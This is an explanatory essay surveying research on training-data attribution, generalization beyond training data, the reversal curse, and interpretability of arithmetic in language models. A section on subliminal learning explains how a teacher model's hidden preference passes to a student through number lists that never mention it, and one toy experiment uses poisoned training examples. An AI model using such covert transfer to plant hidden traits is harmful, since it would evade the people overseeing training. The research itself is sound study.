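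The calculation is much harder for a large model, because with 7 billion parameters the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers of the network as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method that can compute influence exactly but requires working backwards through the whole training run for each output.

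These compromises also change what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as measuring how the trained model would respond if a sentence counted slightly more in training, not as directly predicting the effect of retraining without the sentence. Influence scores are therefore estimates themselves, and what they estimate depends on the approximations used.

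### Documents that state facts and documents that show methods

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to compare how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions of types that it got right at least 80% of the time. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

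Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, because ranking the whole training corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computing power as pretraining. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. For the reasoning questions, they also counted cases where the steps were spread across separate documents.

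| Share of questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. One was when the Beinecke Library opened. Some of the documents contained the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for matching words would have missed them.

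For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions checked, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that stated the result of a reasoning step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these ranked outside the top 500 for influence. The influential documents more often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice exercise that both gave the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents explaining how to find a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

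A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. There was little such overlap among most factual questions, or among control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

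Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have retrieved the answers from rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and the tasks used small, common numbers. But a common sum such as 7 − 4 = 3 may appear on so many pages that no single page has much influence, just as no single sentence was the source of "blue". This would hide retrieval of the arithmetic steps. Hidden retrieval is a less convincing explanation for the slope questions, where documents showing the method repeatedly ranked near the top.

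The study covered simple mathematics and left out the influence of the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues don't rule out that models sometimes retrieve answers to reasoning problems, especially if those answers appear often in training. For the questions they tested, though, the evidence counts against the simplest claim about tracing, that an answer comes from a document that contains it. The evidence is compatible with a looser claim, that a model's method comes from documents that demonstrate it. The model would then be more like a pupil who learned to find slopes from a textbook and can answer questions whose answers aren't in it.

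### Do influence scores find the right documents?

All of this assumes the rankings are roughly correct. Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retraining a model. This lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random documents did. They could not run the same test on pretraining.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made that test possible by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned a particular fact. They then selected the test questions that only the first model got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among those removed.

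With the best method, the proportion was as high as 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself". BM25, which only compares words, identified the "himself" sentences perfectly. For facts, the proportion never exceeded 35%. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

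A sentence about Paris that never mentions France may still have helped the model connect the two. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both things a fact connects, and many that mentioned only one, accuracy on well-documented facts fell by less than four percentage points. The models must have been getting many of their answers from something else, possibly including a general tendency to favour certain answers. So when a highly ranked sentence doesn't state the fact, the ranking may have failed or the sentence may have had a real, indirect influence, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

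*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores were only weakly related to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods that use gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were reliably right more than 75% of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information. When the methods used different kinds, only pairs of a shared-word method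 and an embedding method passed 65%.

This disagreement shows that the methods can't all be measuring the same thing, but it doesn't show which one best estimates the effect of removing a document. It also matters in disputes over credit or blame, where Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

Retraining can settle such disagreements for a very small model. Berdoz and colleagues developed a method that briefly trains a model towards and away from its own output and measures which training passages are most affected. They then retrained a model on a corpus of just 2 million tokens of literature, leaving out the 20 to 100 passages that each method ranked highest. Removing the passages their own method chose raised the loss on the outputs most, but they tested only four outputs. On encyclopedia text, where an output and its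 sources often share names, BM25 was highly competitive in a quicker test without full retraining.

### Learning a rule from indirect evidence

The most extensive retraining test concerned grammar. Dai and colleagues trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. Each test question offered two sentences that differed in one detail. In one pair, the models had to prefer "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" to the same sentence ending in "itself". To do this, they needed to connect the pronoun to "patients", even though "couch" is closer.

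For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the training sentences that showed it directly. From the rest, they took the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained new models without them. For comparison, they trained other models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They evaluated the models on test pairs they had not used to choose the sentences.

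Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences that BM25 had picked for similar vocabulary. The influential sentences were fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing the set for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon but only 0.3 on any other.

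One influential sentence for the pronoun test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It shows "themselves" referring back to the plural subject of its verb, but it has no relative clause like "who can sell some couch". The models had apparently learned part of the rule from simpler sentences. Other evidence was more direct. For the choice between "this sketch" and "this sketches", one influential sentence contained "those products", which follows the same rule with a different noun.

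The experiment is good evidence that influence scores can identify groups of sentences that matter, and that a document can affect an output without matching it or stating the answer. Models can also pick up traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits. The largest drops in accuracy generally came from phenomena the models had barely learned, where accuracy was sometimes near or below the 50% expected from guessing, so those drops may reflect unstable preferences more than knowledge of grammar. Because Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time, their results don't measure how much any single sentence contributed.

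## What decides a model's answer where the training data run out?

Dai and colleagues' models learned part of the rule for "themselves" from simpler sentences, so training documents can affect how a model handles sentences quite unlike them. But some inputs are so far from the training data that the data don't support one answer over another, and a network still returns a next-token distribution for them. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it has zero or negligible probability under the training distribution. Two models that fit the data equally well can behave differently on such inputs, and collecting more data of the same kind may not show which is better.

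### Same loss, different answers

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a tiny artificial language. Every string in it is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". Two rules define these strings:

- Rule 1: there are as many a's as b's.
- Rule 2: no "a" comes after a "b".

The prompt "abaa" already breaks rule 2, so no ending can make it grammatical. A model can still keep rule 1 by adding "bb", which gives "abaabb", with three of each letter.

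Training doesn't favour "bb" over any other ending. In the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model's, each string counts in proportion to its true probability. Every string that begins with "abaa" has a true probability of zero, so it adds nothing, whatever probability the model gives it. Suppose two models match the true distribution exactly, so both always stop after "ab" and never write "abaa". If a user types "abaa", one model might continue with "bb" and the other with "aaaa", yet their test losses would be identical.

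A larger corpus might contain the sentence about Walden Pond that the counting estimator couldn't handle, but even an infinite corpus of these strings would never contain "abaa". Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if unlimited data cannot determine it. Here there isn't even an estimand, a quantity to be estimated, because the true distribution does not define what follows "abaa". It is therefore hard to say what the model's output would be an estimate of.

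Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on these strings. They then gave it eight-letter prompts that no ending could make grammatical and checked whether its completions kept rule 1. For comparison, they trained one version with extra "helpful" examples of such prompts, whose endings balanced the a's and b's, and another with "poisoned" examples, whose endings left one letter too many.

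| Training data | Loss on ordinary strings | Completions that kept rule 1 | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |
| With poisoned examples | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |

The losses are only approximately equal, but such a large difference in behaviour could not be predicted from them. Those two models learned what to do with a broken prompt from the helpful and poisoned examples. The ordinary model had no such examples, yet it kept rule 1 in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

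### When the input is merely rare

Ordinary text is less tidy than this language. People write all kinds of nonsense, so perhaps no prompt has a probability of exactly zero. If so, unlimited data would in principle determine every prediction. Reizinger and colleagues have a weaker result for this case, which covers inputs so rare that errors on them hardly affect the loss.

The result concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. For example, given "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →", the model writes "pain", the French for bread. Reizinger and colleagues start with an idealised distribution of documents for which earlier researchers had proved that a perfect model would learn in context. They then construct a second model that differs from the perfect one only in its answer after a long list of examples,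 where it gives the second-best answer a slightly higher probability than the best one.

Suppose the perfect model gives "pain" a probability of 0.7 and "pomme" 0.2. The altered model could give them 0.449 and 0.451, so its most probable answer would be wrong. On that prompt, the change adds about 0.15 to the KL divergence. If only one text in a billion has this form, the overall divergence is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which no test could detect. The probability of a list of examples falls exponentially with its length, so longer lists can make the divergence as small as we like.

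The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce one. Real language models do learn in context, and low loss can't fully explain why, because a model without that ability could have almost the same loss.

### What is known about inductive bias

Nobody has a complete account of the inductive biases of language models. The best-documented is a bias toward simplicity. Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions whose outputs are easy to compress, and that networks in training learn simple patterns before complex ones. Even untrained language models favour simple sequences.

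Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, followed a transformer as it learned the language of a's and b's. It first learned to produce strings that obeyed the easier rule, and only later learned to limit itself to grammatical ones. This may help explain why a model can keep following one rule after a prompt has broken the other. Mészáros and colleagues also propose that a rational model should extend the simplest rules consistent with its data where those data run out. No computer could follow this standard exactly, but it gives some basis for calling a continuation of "abaa" right.

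Architecture also affects the answer. Mészáros and colleagues compared five kinds of network on six artificial languages and found that none was best overall. Transformers did best on the languages with more complex grammars. On the simplest class of languages, they did worse than the LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory. In one of these simple languages, every string starts with "b" and contains an even number of a's. After prompts that wrongly started with "a", the LSTM still made the number of a's even 86% of the time, compared with 45% for the transformer and 50% by chance. The transformer did no better on grammatical prompts, so it had not learned the rule at all, even though the two networks had nearly equal test losses (0.276 and 0.277).

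A few people tried the same task after seeing three examples and did about as well as Mamba, a newer design that kept the rule 59% of the time. The group was too small to support a firm conclusion, but its mistakes show that people don't always extend a rule correctly either.

The random starting point of training also seems to affect the outcome. The transformer's results on the even-number rule varied so much across five runs that some runs must have followed the rule almost always and others almost never. Reizinger and colleagues' ordinary models varied less, but their results still ranged from 34% to 63% even though they all learned from the same strings.

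### Facts that no document states

Because most commercial models' training data are secret, researchers fine-tune the models on new information and test what they can infer from it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from five unnamed cities to known ones. One document might state that "City 50337", which stood for Paris, is 16,900 km from Sydney. No document named any of the five cities or gave its distance from anywhere within 2,000 km. When later asked to name each city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They could often pick out the local food as well.

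A single distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and fixing a point generally takes three distances, so no one document contained the answer. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt and required an immediate answer, the models failed to identify the city. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably identified it during fine-tuning, not by recalling the distances when asked.

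In another task, each document reported individual coin tosses, and the models later had to say how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. The models' answers were often wrong, but Treutlein and colleagues could use the probability each model gave to "0.8" to tell which of the two coins it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. This is estimation in the textbook sense, but no document states the quantity being estimated, which is the coin's bias. The result therefore fits the description of outputs as estimates and counts against the claim about limits.

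Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. Their models could write correct definitions of most simple functions from inputs and outputs alone, but had trouble with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including that models can describe behaviour they were trained to display and that they learn more from sources that the rest of the training data confirms.

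### The reversal curse

Models of the same generation failed at a much simpler inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. Training on facts that put the name first produced the same failure in reverse. Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

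The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to name those parents' children, it was right only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

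Training on "A is B" only rewards predicting B after A, but a good estimator of text would also make "B is A" more likely, because people often write the same fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders in the fine-tuning data to help the model learn this pattern, and it made no difference. The reversal curse is therefore a flaw in how these models generalise, and the data do not require it.

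Inductive bias offers an explanation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified network and proves that training on facts in one direction leaves the parameters for the opposite direction at zero. The right answer therefore has no advantage over the wrong ones, which matches what Berglund and colleagues measured.

Other training methods produce a different bias. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the curse partly to left-to-right prediction and examines why it is weaker in models that restore hidden words. But these methods may only fill the gap in the training data, without teaching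 a model to infer one order of a fact from the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the missing name. The models appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

The models that Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned could work out a function's input from its output, although their fine-tuning data only went from input to output. They suggest that the reversal curse did not apply because the functions were simple, whereas the link between a name and a description is arbitrary, and because the models had already learned to invert functions in pretraining. So whether a model can go beyond its new data may depend heavily on what it learned before.

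### Reasoning beyond familiar problems

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it works only on problems close to the training data. They trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters in two ways. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

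Each problem combined two operations, and the models had to write out the steps. On combinations they had trained on, every step and answer was correct. In one test, the training data covered applying the cipher twice and combining the cipher with moving the first letter to the end, in either order. The models then had to move the first letter to the end twice, and only 0.01% of their full solutions were correct. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

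Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

*B* is the highest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the test inputs are from the training inputs, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the test inputs never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, which is too high to rule out any possible loss. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail outside its training distribution but does not predict that it will, so the evidence for that conclusion has to come from the experiments alone.

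They support it for these models. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, doubts that we can learn much about reasoning models from a toy example, partly because reasoning probably requires language. The models trained from scratch had also seen only strings of letters, so three combinations of operations were unlikely to teach them the general idea of doing one thing after another. A model trained on ordinary text has seen many examples of that idea.

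Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection by fine-tuning two models with ordinary pretraining, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which showed similar trends. They accept that their artificial tasks may not capture the complexity of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's secret training data. They also found that the models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This could mean that the models had to be trained on each new case separately, or that they had already learned most of what they needed.

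### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student often starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

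Part of the signal is a simple statistical pattern. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Students trained on the random lists learned how often each number occurs, as the claim about training would suggest, and acquired a preference for an animal as a side effect. The frequencies don't refer to animals, so the connection must come from parameters the student already had.

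Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Adjustments that bring the student's numbers closer to the teacher's then tend to bring its other outputs closer too. They found no transfer between models with different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues found that transfer can occur between such models, but that it is far weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, whose teachers had no bias. The table gives their results for Pythia models, all pretrained on the same corpus.

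| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. For OLMo models, sharing the whole model also had the strongest effect, but sharing only the starting parameters had no stronger an effect than sharing only the corpus.

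Subliminal learning can occur without LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that allows parameters to change in only a few directions. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model without LoRA, and Feng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can produce it but needs far more data. These results contradict an earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which dismissed the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA after finding that it disappeared when training could change every parameter freely. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually faded if the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. That finding still stands, and it limits how much the effect is likely to matter in practice.

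Feng and colleagues connect the role of LoRA to the preference for simplicity. They fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose parameters could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student under the tightest LoRA restriction. Other ways of restricting the changes also strengthened the effect. They hypothesize that simpler solutions express the hidden preference more strongly. A tightly restricted student can't adjust the probability of each number separately, so adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest change that fits the lists.

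*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism: the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Researchers could not induce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs by adding such a direction, and these preferences did not pass to students either. Tang and colleagues found a similar link, but could no longer detect it after allowing for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

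Skills, like preferences, can pass between models in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words. A student built on the same model, Qwen3.6, was trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions, and its accuracy at counting letters rose by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although training directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

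## Does predicting the next token rule out working an answer out?

Fine-tuned models have given right answers that no training document contained, as when GPT-3.5 identified Paris from its distances to other cities. The model may have worked the answer out. A common objection is that it can't have, because language models only predict the next token. If this objection is sound, it settles the claim about limits for every language model, and nobody needs to test them.

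### The case that it does

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a careful version of the objection. Standard definitions describe reasoning as roughly thinking about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which is a rule that takes a context and returns a probability for each possible next token. To count as logical, such a rule would have to meet two conditions:

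- Rewriting a context in a way that preserves its logic should hardly change the probabilities.
- If a rule of logic leads from statement A to statement B, the model should give B a probability close to 1 after A.

Given the context "All whales are mammals and Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a", a model that met both conditions would put nearly all its probability on "mammal", whichever premise came first.

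Minimising log loss requires neither condition. A model lowers its loss by matching the text, so it becomes consistent only to the extent that consistency helps it predict. In Højer's words, training "loosely enforces strong regularities in the data". What looks like logic is then a set of approximate regularities that may not hold for the next question. Højer prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

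Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by looking at explanations in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Philosophers call inference from an effect to a likely cause abduction. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn may infer that it rained, although a sprinkler could also have done it. Floridi and colleagues argue that a chatbot only appears to reason this way. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then settle on the battery. In their view, the model has absorbed many explanations of car trouble and reproduces their usual form, which includes ending with the most likely cause. They say the underlying process is entirely stochastic, meaning that it runs on probabilities learned from text.

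They also consider whether newer models escape the argument by reasoning at length before answering. They reply that GPT-5.1 is still a token-completion model. Its reasoning consists of extra tokens, hidden from the user, that it uses as a scratchpad.

### What the description leaves open

Højer's description is accurate, but it fits many systems, including ones that work answers out. A program could read "36+59=", add the columns, carry the 1, and return a probability of 1 for "95". That program is also a Markov kernel, because it takes a context and returns probabilities for the next token. The definition specifies only the input and the output, so it can't rule out steps in between.

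Højer's point about the missing guarantee is better. Højer cites several studies in which models violated logical consistency, but people violate it too. Højer takes the standard of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who are best known for showing how often people violate it. We usually conclude from such violations that people reason imperfectly. A model's inconsistency supports the conclusion that the model reasons imperfectly just as well as it supports Højer's conclusion.

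The word "stochastic" also describes only part of the process. Chance enters when developers set the starting parameters and when the software picks a token, but a trained network computes its scores by fixed arithmetic. Floridi and colleagues note that randomness can depend on the level of description. In their example, a man called Jones wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to a stranger, but anyone who has seen the coin can predict them. Likewise, calling a model's output random doesn't explain how the network arrived at the probabilities.

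A reasoning model still predicts one token at a time when it writes in a scratchpad, but the extra tokens change what it can compute. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can calculate if it answers immediately. If it writes down an intermediate result first, it can use that result in later steps. Højer cites a proof that writing out steps makes a model strictly more expressive, meaning that it can compute things it couldn't compute without them. Højer also cites a study in which nonsensical steps improved performance on certain tasks, so the written steps don't necessarily describe the calculation that produced the answer.

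Floridi and colleagues also suggest that when a model outperforms people, it may have been trained on many similar problems and might fail if the format changed. This could well be right about a particular model and test. Researchers can check this prediction about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the model predicts tokens.

### Three replies to the word "only"

Millière and Buckner call this inference the Redescription Fallacy. They point out that by the same logic a brain could not think, because its activity is only neurons firing. They add that knowing a model's architecture, training objective, size and data is often not enough to determine what it can do.

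Past arguments about what neural networks can't do in principle are a reason for caution. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not account for the way people recombine familiar parts, unless the networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. Researchers later tested this by training networks on some combinations of words in artificial commands, such as "jump twice", and testing them on others. Early results were poor, but according to Millière and Buckner, many transformers have since reached good to perfect accuracy, some with changes to the architecture and some with extra training data. Because good scores don't show whether a network uses symbols and rules or does something else, Millière and Buckner want evidence from inside the network.

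Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that anyone who wants a reductive description could go further than tokens and call a model "just" a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic on lists of numbers. People reject that description because developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens well. But developers then adjust the model until it answers questions well, so by the same reasoning it has become a question answerer. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy, with colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reformulated it for that purpose.

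This is a sensible account of what a chatbot is for, but it doesn't explain much about how one works. Developers could in principle tune an enormous table of stored replies until users liked its answers, and the table would then count as a question answerer without working anything out. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue from explanation. Suppose one model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, and another can do the reverse. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference, but the difference in their training data might explain it completely. Their more relevant point is that a model also learns a network of relations among tokens, which captures how sentences and paragraphs fit together.

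Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, address linguists' version of the argument. It begins with Noam Chomsky's 1957 observation that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it can't be distinguished from nonsense by simple word statistics. The argument is that grammar depends on structure, so language models can't have learned it because they are statistical systems trained on strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald call this the String Statistics Strawman. They accept that the models are statistical and learn from strings, but not that these facts rule out learning grammar. Children learn language from sound, and nobody infers from this that they can represent only sounds.

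They also point out that a system can be both probabilistic and structured. A probabilistic grammar builds each sentence from nested phrases and attaches a probability to each way of building one. Whether a network learns such structure can depend on details of its training. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, the correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause to the front. A cruder rule moves the first "is" and gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Futrell and Mahowald describe an early experiment in which networks learned a crude rule based on word order, and a later one in which models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the structural rule.

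These replies show that predicting the next token doesn't rule out working an answer out, but they don't show that a model does so. Futrell and Mahowald write that whether models implement such systems in a given case "is empirical".

### Why addition makes a good test

Addition is a convenient test case because people generally agree on what it means to work out a sum and on what the alternatives are. A model might add columns and carry, as children learn to, it might recall stored answers, or it might use a method that is neither of these.

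For small numbers, we can't tell from test scores whether a model has memorized the sums or works them out. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters could easily store them all. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, gets 98% of them right. To find out how, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the lists of numbers that pass between layers in this model and in two older ones, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

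All three models represent a number as a set of positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks. The position on each circle is the number modulo the circle's period, meaning the remainder after dividing by the period. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 0 to 9 sit 36 degrees apart and 10 returns to the start, so the position gives the last digit. On a circle with a period of 2, even numbers are at the top and odd numbers at the bottom. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. They call the whole arrangement a helix, the shape made by stretching a circle along a line.

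You can add two numbers on a circle by turning the hand through one number's angle and then the other's. The table shows the steps for 6 + 8.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Total angle | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The circle of 10 shows that the answer ends in 4, and the circle of 100 shows that it is 14 rather than 4 or 24. The circle of 100 would be enough by itself if the arithmetic were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of 2, which makes that mistake easy to rule out. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of later work by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests this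 as the reason for the extra circles but treats the question as partly open.

A network can contain circles without using them, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses them to add. While the model processed one sum, they replaced its internal numbers for the first term with the values their helix predicted for a different term, then measured how much the score of the new sum's answer rose. Copying in the model's full internal numbers for the new term raised the score by 8.3. The helix, which has only nine components, raised it by 7.2. A polynomial curve raised it by 3.1, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

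The helix worked less well for other operations. A general-purpose summary of the internal numbers worked better for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder, and solving a simple equation, so some of what these models use for arithmetic must lie outside the circles. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of the additions right, so whatever procedure it used was far from reliable.

### Six months after August

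If a model has a procedure for adding, it should be able to use that procedure for problems that don't look like sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the twelve months in a circle, which suggested that Llama might answer by moving six steps round the circle to February.

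To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 using the same circular representations that it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues traced the key step to 28 neurons in layer 18 of the network's 32 layers, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching off those 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 also included nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours.

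Each neuron responds in a repeating pattern. One fires for both 6 o'clock and 16 o'clock, for example, because it belongs to the circle of 10. No single neuron holds the answer. Each neuron in a circle contributes an arrow with a fixed direction and varying length, and these add up to an arrow that points at the sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that handle odd and even, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected from the argument about small errors.

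Finding the position on a circle at the sum of two angles involves multiplication. For example, the horizontal position is cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Neurons in Llama multiply two readings, and in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends on the month, day or hour and the other on the number to be added. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the network combine the two.

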